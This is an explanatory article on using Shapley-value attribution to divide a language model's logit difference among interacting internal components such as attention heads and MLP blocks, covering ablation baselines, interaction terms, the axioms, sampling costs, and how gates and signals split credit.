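# Shapley-style attribution among internal causes that interact, and its limits

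## What does it mean to divide credit among a model's internal components?

Shapley-style attribution is a family of methods for dividing a number among the causes that jointly produced it. The name comes from the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. Under this rule, each player receives the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the players could join. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, apply the same idea to the parts of a network. They take the amount by which the network scores one answer above another and assign each part a share of it. This is simple when the parts' effects add up. When one part works only through another, or two parts do the same job, the effects do not add up, and it is no longer obvious what a share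 means.

### Components and the residual stream

A component is an internal part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately. Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. A standard layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position by itself. An attention head or an MLP block can count as a component, and so can a single neuron, which is one number inside an MLP block, or a learned feature, which is a pattern of activity that a researcher extracts with an auxiliary network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that features are appealing because single neurons often respond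 strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. The numbers a component produces on a given input are its activation.

The number of components that share the credit depends on how finely the model is divided. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted 234 attention heads and MLP blocks combined in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and 1,188 in the larger Qwen3 4B. The models in their study have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each. For Gemma 2 2B, they also used a published set of 425,984 learned features.

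What makes the idea of shares so natural in a transformer is the way components pass on their results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the model as a set of parts connected by a shared channel, the residual stream. Every attention head and MLP block takes its input from this stream and adds its output back in. At the last layer the stream is therefore a plain sum:

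final stream = token embeddings + all attention-head outputs + all MLP-block outputs

The embeddings are the vectors that initially represent the input tokens. The model converts the final stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities.

To divide credit, a researcher has to reduce the output to one number, usually the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure and gives the example of the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The logit difference is a linear function of the final stream, so it splits into one term per component. Layer normalisation complicates this split because it rescales the stream before the components use it, and the scale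 depends on everything in the stream. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a name that has already occurred twice. On a prompt where the duplicated name is the wrong answer, this component contributes +1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components are doing.

Those terms are incomplete as shares of credit, because each covers only what a component adds directly to the final stream. A head in an early layer also changes the input of every later component, and those later components do not respond linearly. Some of them multiply values together. An attention head's output is an attention weight times the content found at the attended position, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of *where* to attend is separable from *what* the head moves. Many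 newer models also use MLP blocks that contain an explicit product, such as the SwiGLU design in Meta's Llama 3, which Barez and colleagues mention. In such a product, the component whose value sets how much of the other passes is the gate, and the other is the signal. An early head that determines where a later head attends can therefore control a large part of the answer while adding nothing directly to the logit difference.

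### Taking a component away

Researchers measure a component's total effect, direct and indirect, by intervening on it. In ablation, they replace the component's activation with a neutral value and record how the output changes. The network cannot run without some value there, so researchers have to choose one, called the baseline, to represent the component's absence.

Zero is the simplest baseline. Li and Subramani call it arbitrary, since nothing guarantees that zero is a neutral value for a component that may never produce it in normal use. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs. Optimal ablation uses a constant that the researcher tunes so that the model's performance suffers as little as possible. Activation patching takes the baseline from another input, and Heimersheim and Nanda set out the procedure with a factual prompt:

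1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Record how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates the components that represent the language of the text, but may miss those that recall the city. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer this kind of baseline because it is precise and tends to keep the model's activations closer to those it normally produces. The drawback is that the experiment misses components that process what the two prompts have in common. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each ending "is the leader of", finds components that deal with the person but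 not those that mark the answer as a country, even if the model needs them to answer.

The effect of the choice of replacement activations varies. When Li and Subramani removed whole groups of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. For groups of neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they had selected the neurons. These correlations are reassuring, though accuracy after a large removal is a much coarser measure than one component's share. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that produce formulas to fit data, reports a less reassuring case. Patching every component with activations from other inputs should have severely damaged the model's performance, but the model still performed well on the sine operator because the replacement activations had not fully erased the information about the right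 token. It also still performed well on addition and multiplication, which were so common in the training data that the model fell back on them by default.

### The value function

To define the value function v, we first choose a list of components among which to divide the credit. For any set S of components from the list, v(S) is the model's output when those in S keep their actual activations and all the others on the list are set to their baseline. Thus v(all) is the output of the untouched model, while v(none) is the output with every listed component at its baseline, which the sine example shows need not be near zero. The total credit to divide is v(all) minus v(none), so it depends on the choice of baseline.

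In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), as in most work of this kind, the kept part of the model runs forward on the original prompt. Each kept component computes from whatever input now reaches it, so its activation may change if an earlier component is at its baseline. Freezing the kept component at its old activation would give a different v.

A component's marginal contribution to a set of other components is the change in v when it joins that set. It has one marginal contribution for each possible set of the others, and these can all differ. Two components form four sets, which take four runs of the model to evaluate. The 234 heads and MLP blocks of Gemma 2 2B form 2^234 sets, roughly 3 followed by 70 zeros, so nobody will ever compute the full value function over the heads and MLP blocks of even a small language model. Two components are enough to show why dividing credit is difficult.

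### When effects do not add

Call the components A and B, and let the rest of the network run as usual. Their effects are additive if the effect of A is the same whether or not B is present. The interaction measures the departure from this:

interaction = v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The expression can be regrouped as [v(both) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(none)], which is the effect of adding A when B is present minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) gives the same rule in cooperative game theory. Exchanging A and B leaves the number unchanged, so it describes the pair and doesn't show which member is responsible for the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, where A is a single component and B is everything that carries information around it, such as the residual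 stream.

Four invented cases cover most of what can go wrong. The numbers are logit differences.

| Case | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Cancelling | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −20 |

In the additive case, each component contributes 5 regardless of the other. The gate case arises when A is 1, B is 10, the output is their product, and both baselines are zero, so the output is zero if either component is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda would call this an AND circuit. In their OR circuit, either component suffices. They give backup attention heads, which take over when another head fails, as an approximate example in real models. In the cancelling case, each component alone would produce the full 10, but together they produce zero, like two switches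 wired to the same lamp so that flipping both leaves it off.

These tables describe the components together with a baseline and an output measure. Change either and the interaction can change too. For a product of a gate g and a signal s, with baselines g₀ and s₀, the formula gives

gs − gs₀ − g₀s + g₀s₀ = (g − g₀)(s − s₀)

With both baselines at zero, the interaction is 1 × 10, the +10 in the table. If the gate's baseline is its average value, 0.5, the signal alone produces 5, the row becomes 0, 0, 5, 10, and the interaction falls to +5, even though the network has not changed. If the gate were fully open on the baseline prompt, the interaction would be zero and the gate would appear to do nothing.

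The choice of output measure has a similar effect. Suppose a model has two possible answers and a logit difference of −4, so it gives the right one a probability of 1.8 per cent. Two components each add 2 to the logit difference, so their effects are additive in logits. In probabilities, either one alone raises the figure to 11.9 per cent and both together raise it to 50 per cent, an interaction of about 28 percentage points that comes entirely from softmax. This is a large part of why Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. They treat additivity in logits as a good working assumption but acknowledge that it sometimes fails, for instance when a component's output depends on the logit difference that earlier components have built up.

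There is also a trap in the sign. The formula above starts from nothing and adds components. Many experiments start from the intact model and remove them, then compare the cost of removing both with the two separate costs. In the gate case, removing A costs 10, removing B costs 10, and removing both still costs only 10, which is 10 *less* than the separate costs combined. Where either suffices, removing one costs nothing and removing both costs 10, which is 10 more. In general,

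[v(both) − v(none)] − [v(both) − v(B)] − [v(both) − v(A)] = −[v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)]

so the pair's interaction keeps its size and flips its sign.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the removal convention for pairs of components, although their formula for a single component and its surroundings uses the adding convention. In one experiment, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences of the form "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The output measure is the average logit of the two-digit endings later than the starting year, minus the average logit of the rest. Removing the MLP block in layer 1 lowered this measure by 0.374, and removing the block in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate reductions. They report this as +0.216 and conclude that the two blocks partly overlap in function.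 In the adding convention it is −0.216, the same sign as the case where either component suffices. For the blocks in layers 0 and 1, where the later depends on the earlier, they report −0.286. This is +0.286 in the adding convention, the same sign as the gate case.

Suppose both components are active and the output is 10. How much of the 10 does each explain? In the additive case, their separate effects add up to 10. In the gate case, adding either component when neither is active has no effect, but removing either from the intact model reduces the output by 10, so the separate effects sum to 0 if measured by adding and 20 if measured by removing. When either component suffices, the sums are 20 for adding and 0 for removing. In the cancelling case, the output with both active is 0, so there is nothing to divide, even though adding or removing either component always changes the output by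 10. The four numbers in the gate's row also don't show which component is the gate and which is the signal, so a rule that uses only those numbers has to treat the two alike.

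## How does the Shapley value divide the credit, and what do its axioms require?

In the gate case, the separate effects summed to 0 when measured by adding and to 20 when measured by removing. The Shapley value averages the two measurements. With two components, A joins first in one order and second in the other, so

share of A = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(B)]

For the gate, A's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, and B also gets 5, so the shares now sum to the output. The additive case and the case where either component suffices also give 5 and 5, so three of the four invented mechanisms yield the same shares.

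### Averaging over orders

The idea is the same with more components, but there are more orders to average over. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* give an example with three players. Here the players are components A, B and C, and the numbers are a tenth of the originals, to resemble logit differences. No component has any effect alone, and v(none) is 0. A and B together produce 9, A and C produce 8, B and C produce 7, and all three produce 12.

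Three components can join in six orders. Each row below gives what a component adds at the moment it joins.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

A adds 5 in both orders where it comes last, because all that matters is which components are already present and not how they got there. Grouping the orders by the set S that precedes component i gives Shapley's formula for n components:

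share of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, and |S| is the number of components in S. Each set's weight is the fraction of the n! orders in which the members of S come before i and the remaining components come after it. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the remaining components in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three components, the weights are 1/3 when A comes first, 1/6 when it joins B alone, 1/6 when it joins C alone and 1/3 when it joins both. A's share is therefore 0/3 + 9/6 + 8/6 + 5/3 = 4.5, as before.

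These weights give every size of S the same total weight, 1/n. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so the ordinary ablation experiment, which removes one component from the intact model, supplies one marginal contribution with a weight of 1/234. Half the weight falls on sets in which most of the other components are at their baseline, so a component's Shapley value depends largely on its effect in heavily damaged versions of the network.

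### The four axioms

The Shapley value is one of many possible averages. The usual argument for choosing it rests on four axioms, which Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, state for players in general.

Efficiency requires the shares to sum to v(all) − v(none), so they account for the whole change in output exactly once. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat this as part of the problem's framing, since the aim is to distribute the entire difference. The Banzhaf value, a rival rule that weights every set of other components equally, does not satisfy efficiency. It assigns A, B and C scores of 5.5, 5 and 4.5, which sum to 15 although the output is only 12.

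Symmetry requires that two components get equal shares if they make the same marginal contribution to every set of the other components. This axiom is meant to make the division impartial, so that a component's name or layer can affect its share only through v.

The null player axiom gives zero credit to a component if adding it to a set of other components never changes v. A backup head that matters only when another head is removed is therefore not a null player, even if removing the backup head from the intact model changes nothing.

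Linearity requires the shares to add when value functions add, and to scale when v is multiplied by a constant. A researcher can therefore average the shares computed on each prompt to get the shares of the average logit difference. Likewise, the shares of the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" equal the shares of the "Paris" logit minus those of the "Rome" logit. Probabilities are not linear in the logits, so linearity gives no such relation between the shares of a logit and the shares of a probability.

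Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify, according to *The Shapley value*. The notes describe it as reasonable when v is an expected payoff, and an average over prompts resembles one. They question it when playing two games together could change how the players behave. This concern is weaker for a trained network, because its components compute the same activations whether a researcher reads one logit or two.

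The Shapley value can also be derived without linearity, but only by accepting another condition in its place. H. P. Young derives it from efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a component's share depends only on its own marginal contributions. Roger Myerson derives it from efficiency and a balance condition, under which keeping B permanently at its baseline must change A's share by as much as keeping A at its baseline changes B's. In the example, both shares fall by 0.5, A's from 4.5 to 4 without B and B's from 4 to 3.5 without A.

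### Why only one rule fits

The uniqueness proof builds every value function out of very simple ones. For any set T of components, let u_T(S) equal 1 if S contains every member of T, and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this a unanimity game. It describes an output that appears only when T is complete. Any value function is a weighted sum of such games:

v(S) = v(none) + Σ d(T) × u_T(S)

The sum runs over all non-empty sets T. The weight d(T) is T's dividend, the part of the output that arises only when every member of T is present. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the concept in 1959, using the decomposition on which Shapley had based his proof, as Dehez (2017) recounts in *On Harsanyi dividends and asymmetric values*. Dividends follow from v one step at a time:

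1. A single component's dividend is v with that component alone, minus v(none).
2. A pair's dividend is v with both, minus v(none), minus the dividends of its two members. This is the interaction of the pair.
3. A larger set's dividend is v with that set, minus v(none), minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets.

Each step has one unknown, so each v has exactly one list of dividends. In the example, the single components have dividends of 0, and the pairs have 9, 8 and 7. The dividend of all three is 12 − (9 + 8 + 7) = −12, which is negative because any two components produce most of what the three produce together.

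Now take one term of the sum, d(T) × u_T, as a game of its own. A component outside T never changes the output, so the null player axiom gives it 0. Any two members of T have identical marginal contributions, since the output is zero until the last member arrives, whoever that is. Symmetry therefore gives them equal shares. Efficiency makes the shares sum to d(T), which leaves d(T)/|T| for each member. Linearity then adds up the terms:

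share of i = Σ d(T)/|T|, over all sets T that contain i

The axioms determine every share, so at most one rule can satisfy them, and averaging over orders does. In any one order, the amounts added sum to v(all) − v(none), because every intermediate value of v is added once and subtracted once. A null player adds nothing in any order. Swapping two interchangeable components in every order swaps their contributions, so their averages are equal. Each marginal contribution is a difference between two values of v, so it is linear in v. For A, the dividends give 9/2 + 8/2 − 12/3 = 4.5, the same as in the table.

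Shapley's 1953 theorem concerned only superadditive games, as *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* notes. In a superadditive game, two groups with no members in common together produce at least the sum of what each produces alone. The case where either component suffices violates this condition, but the proof above does not need it. Shapley also listed three axioms instead of four because his efficiency axiom covers null players too, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows under *Shapley value*.

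*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the value of a particular v even if they hold only for the games obtained by adding and subtracting subgames of v. In a network, a subgame is v with some of the components held permanently at baseline, which a researcher could run as an experiment. This result largely answers the objection that the usual proof of uniqueness applies linearity across an imaginary family of games, while a researcher has only one network and one v.

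### Equal division of every joint effect

The dividend formula shows that the averaging splits each interaction equally among its members, whatever mechanism in the network produced it. Each member of a pair gets half of the pair's interaction, each member of a three-way interaction gets a third, and so on. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) prove a version of this for model inputs in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*. If a model recognises "raining cats and dogs" only when all four words are present, each word receives a quarter of the joint effect. They justify the equal split by noting that the words play the same role in the interaction.

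The members of T are interchangeable in u_T by definition, regardless of how the network computes their joint effect. A gate and its signal therefore get equal shares of their dividend, like any other pair. Any grounds for treating them differently have to come from outside v. Shapley himself considered a weighted version of the value, which divides each dividend in proportion to weights the analyst fixes in advance.

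Symmetry is needed to single out the Shapley value, although Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee omitted it when they introduced SHAP, a widely used method for explaining a model's predictions by its inputs, in 2017. They claimed that three conditions suffice: efficiency, a zero share for missing features, and consistency, which prevents a feature's share from shrinking when its marginal contributions grow. Sundararajan and Najmi disprove this with the product x₁x₂x₃, where each variable equals 1 when present and almost always 0 when absent. Their alternative rule always adds the variables in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and gives each the amount it adds to the product. The product stays at zero until x₃ is added, so the shares are 0, 0 and 1. This rule satisfies all three conditions but differs from the Shapley value, which gives each variable one third because of symmetry.

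A related mistake can arise in Deep SHAP, a faster variant that applies the Shapley value layer by layer, because its shares can depend on how the network arranges a calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi work through the same product, x₁x₂x₃, with every variable at 1 and a baseline of 0. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, the layer-by-layer shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, and applying the Shapley value to the whole calculation gives each variable 1/3.

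Even with the full Shapley value, a component's share depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the other components. Suppose A and B in the three-component example are two neurons, and a second researcher treats them as a single block. Alone, the block produces 9 and C produces 0, and together they produce 12. The block's share is ½ × 9 + ½ × 12 = 10.5, which leaves 1.5 for C, compared with 3.5 when A and B were separate. The difference comes entirely from the three-way dividend of −12, which the rule now divides between two components instead of three. Zheng and colleagues point out that neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf value can remove such conflicts between groupings.

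Uniqueness also holds only once v is fixed. The axioms constrain how the shares relate to v but give no guidance on choosing v, which may relate to the network in surprising ways. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of an output equal to y², on data where x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5. Let v(S) be the average output over the data points that match the present input on the variables in S. Matching x = 5 alone then gives an average output of 25. The variables x and y each receive 11.25, although x does not appear in the formula. This violates no axiom, because x is not a null player of v. If v instead sets absent variables to a fixed baseline, x receives a share of zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

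### Shares as solo effects plus interactions

*Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) rewrites the Shapley value without dividends. The formula starts with a component's solo effect, v(i) − v(none), and adds a weighted sum of its interactions with each other component, measured in every possible context. The context matters because a third component can change how two others interact. In the running example, A and B interact by +9 when C is at baseline. When C is active, their interaction is 12 − 8 − 7 + 0 = −3. The interaction between A and C is +8 when B is at baseline and −4 when B is active.

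The formula follows from tracking A's marginal contribution as the components before it arrive. In the order B, C, A, it begins at A's solo effect of 0. B's arrival raises it by 9, and C's arrival, with B already present, lowers it by 4, which leaves the 5 in the table. Averaging over all six orders gives

share of A = 0 + (9 + 8)/3 − (3 + 4)/6 = 4.5

Negative interactions lower a component's share, which Chang and colleagues regard as a defect. In one of their examples, components form two groups, and the output adds the largest amount supplied by an active member of the first group to the largest supplied by an active member of the second. The first group's members can supply 1, 1, 1 and 4, and the second group's can supply 6, 6, 6 and 7. The member that supplies 7 receives a Shapley value of 2.5, less than the 3.25 of the member that supplies 4, because in most orderings it is added when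 another member is already supplying 6.

They argue that efficiency suits convex games, in which no two players interact negatively in any context. In these games, everyone gains from joining the full group, so it makes sense to divide what the full group produces. They propose keeping only the positive interactions, which gives the two members 7 and 4.

This repairs the ranking, but the scores no longer divide the output, which is a serious drawback. Every interaction in that example is zero or negative, so their rule returns the solo effects, which sum to 32 for an output of 11. Such scores can indicate how much a component could produce by itself. The reformulation makes it easier to see the question of how much credit redundant components deserve, but does not settle it.

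### Cost and sampling

An exact calculation needs all 2^n values of v, which means 8 runs of the model for three components, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. With more components than that, researchers have to estimate the Shapley values.

The simplest estimate samples the orders. Rozemberczki and colleagues trace it to a 2009 paper by Castro and co-workers:

1. Draw an order at random, with every order equally likely.
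2. Run the model with every listed component at its baseline.
3. Restore the components one at a time in the chosen order, and record how much v changes at each step.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each component's recorded changes.

One order gives a marginal contribution for every component. With 234 components, each order takes 233 new runs, since v(none) and v(all) need computing only once. The estimates are correct on average, and they sum to v(all) − v(none) even after a single order.

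The precision of Shapley values estimated from sampled orders depends on how strongly the components interact. A purely additive component adds the same amount in every order, so one order is enough. In the table, A adds between 0 and 9, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The standard error of its share is 0.35 after 100 orders, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 1,225 orders. For 234 components with a similar spread, reaching that precision takes about 285,000 runs of the model for each prompt.

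Rozemberczki and colleagues describe a sampling method that can reduce the computation by sampling separately for each position in the order. In the example, A adds 0 when it comes first, 8 or 9 when second, and 5 when last. Averaging one sample from each position therefore gives either 4.33 or 4.67, close to the exact value of 4.5.

Another approach pairs each order with its reverse. If components interact only in pairs, one such pair of orders gives the exact answer, because each partner comes before A in exactly one of them. With three-way dividends, the errors in the two orders no longer cancel. For A, the estimate from a reversed pair has a standard deviation of 2.83, slightly worse than the 2.47 from two independent orders.

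Lundberg and Lee's method uses sets of components instead of orders. It runs the model on a sample of sets and fits one number per component, so that the numbers for the components in each set add up as closely as possible to that set's v. The fit gives the most weight to very small and very large sets. Rozemberczki and colleagues report that Covert and co-workers later found this estimate to have a small bias but to vary much less than an unbiased version. Sampling each set together with its complement made the estimate converge about ten times faster.

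## Why does the Shapley value mislead when one component gates another?

More sampling brings an estimate closer to the exact Shapley value, but for a gate and its signal the exact value can itself mislead. A product of two numbers is enough to show how. Let the output be g × a, where g is the gate's activation and a is the signal's, and let g₀ and a₀ be their baselines. The four values of v are

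v(none) = g₀a₀, v(gate) = ga₀, v(signal) = g₀a, v(both) = ga

Averaging each component's two marginal contributions gives

share of gate = ½(ga₀ − g₀a₀) + ½(ga − g₀a) = ½(g − g₀)(a + a₀)

share of signal = ½(ag₀ − a₀g₀) + ½(ag − a₀g) = ½(a − a₀)(g + g₀)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the same formulas and, among other uses, applies them to divide a change in an advertiser's spending between the number of clicks and the price per click. A component's share is its activation minus its baseline, multiplied by the average of the other component's actual and baseline values. The researcher therefore chooses two of the four numbers in each formula, the baselines.

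### How the baseline moves the credit

Suppose the gate is fully open at 1, the signal is 10 and the signal's baseline is 0. The output is 10, and v(none) is 0 whatever the gate's baseline is.

| Gate's baseline | v(gate) | v(signal) | Gate's share | Signal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, g₀ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Half open, g₀ = 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Open, g₀ = 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

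The network and the prompt are the same in every row. A researcher who uses zero ablation will conclude that the gate and the signal matter equally, while one who patches from a prompt where the gate is also open will conclude that the gate does nothing. If the baseline prompt instead has the same signal but a closed gate, the gate gets 10 and the signal gets 0.

One good reply is that a gate open on both prompts should get a share of zero, because it cannot explain why the outputs differ. This extends the reasoning about inputs in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In that paper, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes no sense without saying what the input would have been instead, and that an input whose value equals its average contributes nothing to the output's departure from the average. Sundararajan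 and Najmi count the choice of baseline as an advantage. In their example, someone explains a refused loan with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that the whole attribution goes to things the applicant can change.

This reply works for all three rows of the table, which are answers to different questions. Quoting the last row without its baseline would be a mistake, because "the gate's share is 0" sounds like a statement about the network in general.

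The reply fails when the signal changes sign. Suppose the signal favours "Paris" over "Rome" by 10 on the original prompt and "Rome" over "Paris" by 10 on the baseline prompt, where the gate is closed. Then a₀ is −10, and the gate's share is ½ × 1 × (10 − 10) = 0. This time the gate does differ from its baseline. Opening it lowers the logit difference by 10 if the signal has its baseline value and raises it by 10 if the signal has its original value, and the two effects average to zero.

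The null player axiom gives an idle component a share of zero, but the axioms don't imply that a component with a share of zero is idle. Chang and colleagues designed their rule, which keeps only the positive interactions, partly so that a zero share would imply this. Their guarantee covers only games in which no component has an effect alone, and the gate here has a solo effect of −10. Its interaction with the signal is +20, so their rule also gives it a share of −10 + ½ × 20 = 0.

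If no single baseline is compelling, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging the shares over many baselines. Mean ablation, which sets each component to its own mean, gives a different result when the gate and signal vary together. Suppose the gate is 1 and the signal is 10 on half of all prompts, and both are 0 on the rest. On a prompt where the gate is 1, averaging the shares over real baseline prompts gives each component 2.5. Mean ablation sets the gate to 0.5 and the signal to 5, and gives each a share of 3.75. The totals differ because mean ablation makes v(none) equal to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, while the average output over real prompts is 5.

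### The gate decides whether, the signal decides what

When both baselines are zero, the gate and signal make identical marginal contributions, so symmetry requires equal shares, even though they play different roles in the network. The signal is usually a vector, which might favour "Paris" on a prompt about France and "Berlin" on one about Germany. The gate scales whatever vector it receives. We would point to the signal to explain why the model answered "Paris" and not some other city, and to the gate to explain why this part of the network affected the answer at all. The value function doesn't capture this difference, because it records only one number on one prompt for each combination of active and baseline components.

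The sizes of the activations don't affect the split either. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) considers a model that multiplies d independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Every input gets 1/d of the output, even if one is much larger than the rest. By the same rule, a gate of 0.1 and a signal of 100 would each get half of an output of 10. The paper compares this with giving the same score to every input that matters in a linear model, which would not help us decide which input to change.

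This objection is weaker inside a network, where the size of an activation depends partly on the choice of units. Doubling a signal and halving the weights applied to it leaves the network's output unchanged. Sun and Sundararajan make independence from units one of their axioms, and it leads directly to the equal split. If we measure the signal in units of 10, its value becomes 1 and the output becomes 10 × 1 × 1. The gate and signal then enter the formula in the same way, so symmetry gives them 5 each.

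Units do not explain away differences in how steeply the output responds. As *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows, the Shapley value also splits a term such as x₁³x₂ equally between the two variables. If x₁ is the gate, doubling it multiplies the output by eight, whereas doubling the signal only doubles the output. This is true in any units. The Shapley value cannot reflect the difference because it uses only the endpoints, with each variable fully at baseline or fully at its actual value. (Integrated gradients, which agrees with it on a plain product, uses the points in between.)

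The main defence of the equal split is that it is neutral. Sun and Sundararajan see "no *a priori* reason" to treat variables differently. Methods for neural components, including those in *Neuron Shapley* (2020) and *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (2025), have adopted the same axioms. *Who Does What in Deep Learning* defines v(S) as the network's performance with only the units in S, and gives the four axioms as its reason for using the Shapley value. Equal division is a sensible default for someone who knows only v.

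Researchers who study a network's internals usually know more than v captures, because they can see in the architecture which component multiplies which. An equal split ignores this knowledge, and a reader may take it as evidence that the two components do equally important jobs. Attribution rules that drop the symmetry requirement can use the knowledge, but in this example they can justify almost any answer. Always adding the gate first gives all 10 to the signal, and always adding the signal first gives all 10 to the gate.

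### Dividing the same gate in different ways

A single gate often controls many signals. Suppose a gate with value 1 multiplies the sum of three signals, 2, 3 and 5, and all the baselines are zero. The gate has a dividend of 2 with the first signal, 3 with the second and 5 with the third. The Shapley value gives the gate half of each dividend, so the gate gets 5 and the signals get 1, 1.5 and 2.5.

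The gate would still get half the credit if there were a hundred signals of 0.1 each. Its share would be 5 and each signal's would be 0.05, so the gate would rank far ahead of every signal. That ranking is accurate for predicting the effect of removal, since removing the gate lowers the total by 10 and removing one signal lowers it by 0.1, the same ratio of 100 to 1. But it would be wrong to infer that the gate holds half of the network's information about the answer.

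The signal's share of the credit shrinks as more gates are placed in series. If k gates multiply one signal and all the baselines are zero, the output has a single dividend, which the signal and the gates split equally, so the signal gets 1/(k + 1) of it. For an output of 10, the signal gets 5 with one gate, 3.33 with two and 1 with nine. A researcher who describes one gate as the product of two factors therefore cuts the signal's share from 5 to 3.33 and raises the gate's total from 5 to 6.67, even though the network has not changed.

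This choice arises in every attention head. The attention weight depends on a query, computed at the attending position, and a key, computed at the position it attends to. The value is the content the head moves. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) apply the Shapley formula to these three parts of each head. They run the head with all eight combinations of queries, keys and values from an original prompt and a contrasting one, and measure how strongly its output points towards the right answer. If a head contributed only when all three came from the original prompt, the value would get a third of the credit, or half if they treated the query and key as a single attention pattern.

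They take their baseline from a contrasting prompt, and the resulting shares are very uneven. In one of their tests, GPT-2 small has to complete "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle to" with "Mary". The heads that copy the right name to the output get most of their credit through the query, and a group of heads that routes information to them gets most of its credit through the key. So real heads do not all behave like the invented gate with zero baselines.

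Even so, a small share for the value would not show that the content of a head is unimportant. If a head copies whichever name it attends to, and both prompts contain the same two names, only the place it attends to changes. The value would then get almost nothing because it barely differs between the prompts, just as the gate gets nothing when it is already open at baseline.

Splitting a gate into redundant copies has the opposite effect to splitting it into factors. Kumar and colleagues examine a model with an exact copy of one of its inputs, using a value function that assigns either copy the same value as both. If we apply their formula to a signal of 10 with two interchangeable gates, the signal's share rises from 5 to 6.67 and each gate gets 1.67. The signal's share of the same output can therefore be 3.33, 5 or 6.67, depending on whether the researcher describes the gate as two necessary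 factors, one component or two interchangeable ones.

Similar effects occur with ordinary model inputs. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) found that routine choices about how to encode race or group ages into ranges can change which inputs SHAP presents as important. The paper warns that someone could exploit this to hide discrimination.

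An advertising example from Sun and Sundararajan shows that grouping can even reverse the sign of a share. In that example, the price per click acts on the number of clicks much as a gate acts on a signal.

| | Search price | Search clicks | Website price | Website clicks | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 | $0.505 |
| After | $2 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 | $0.0396 |

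Both prices double, but the average price falls because most of the later clicks are cheap. Total spending rises by $299. If we treat the average price as one factor and total clicks as the other, the product formula gives price a share of about −$2,397. If we treat the two kinds of advertisement separately and add their price shares, we get +$150.50.

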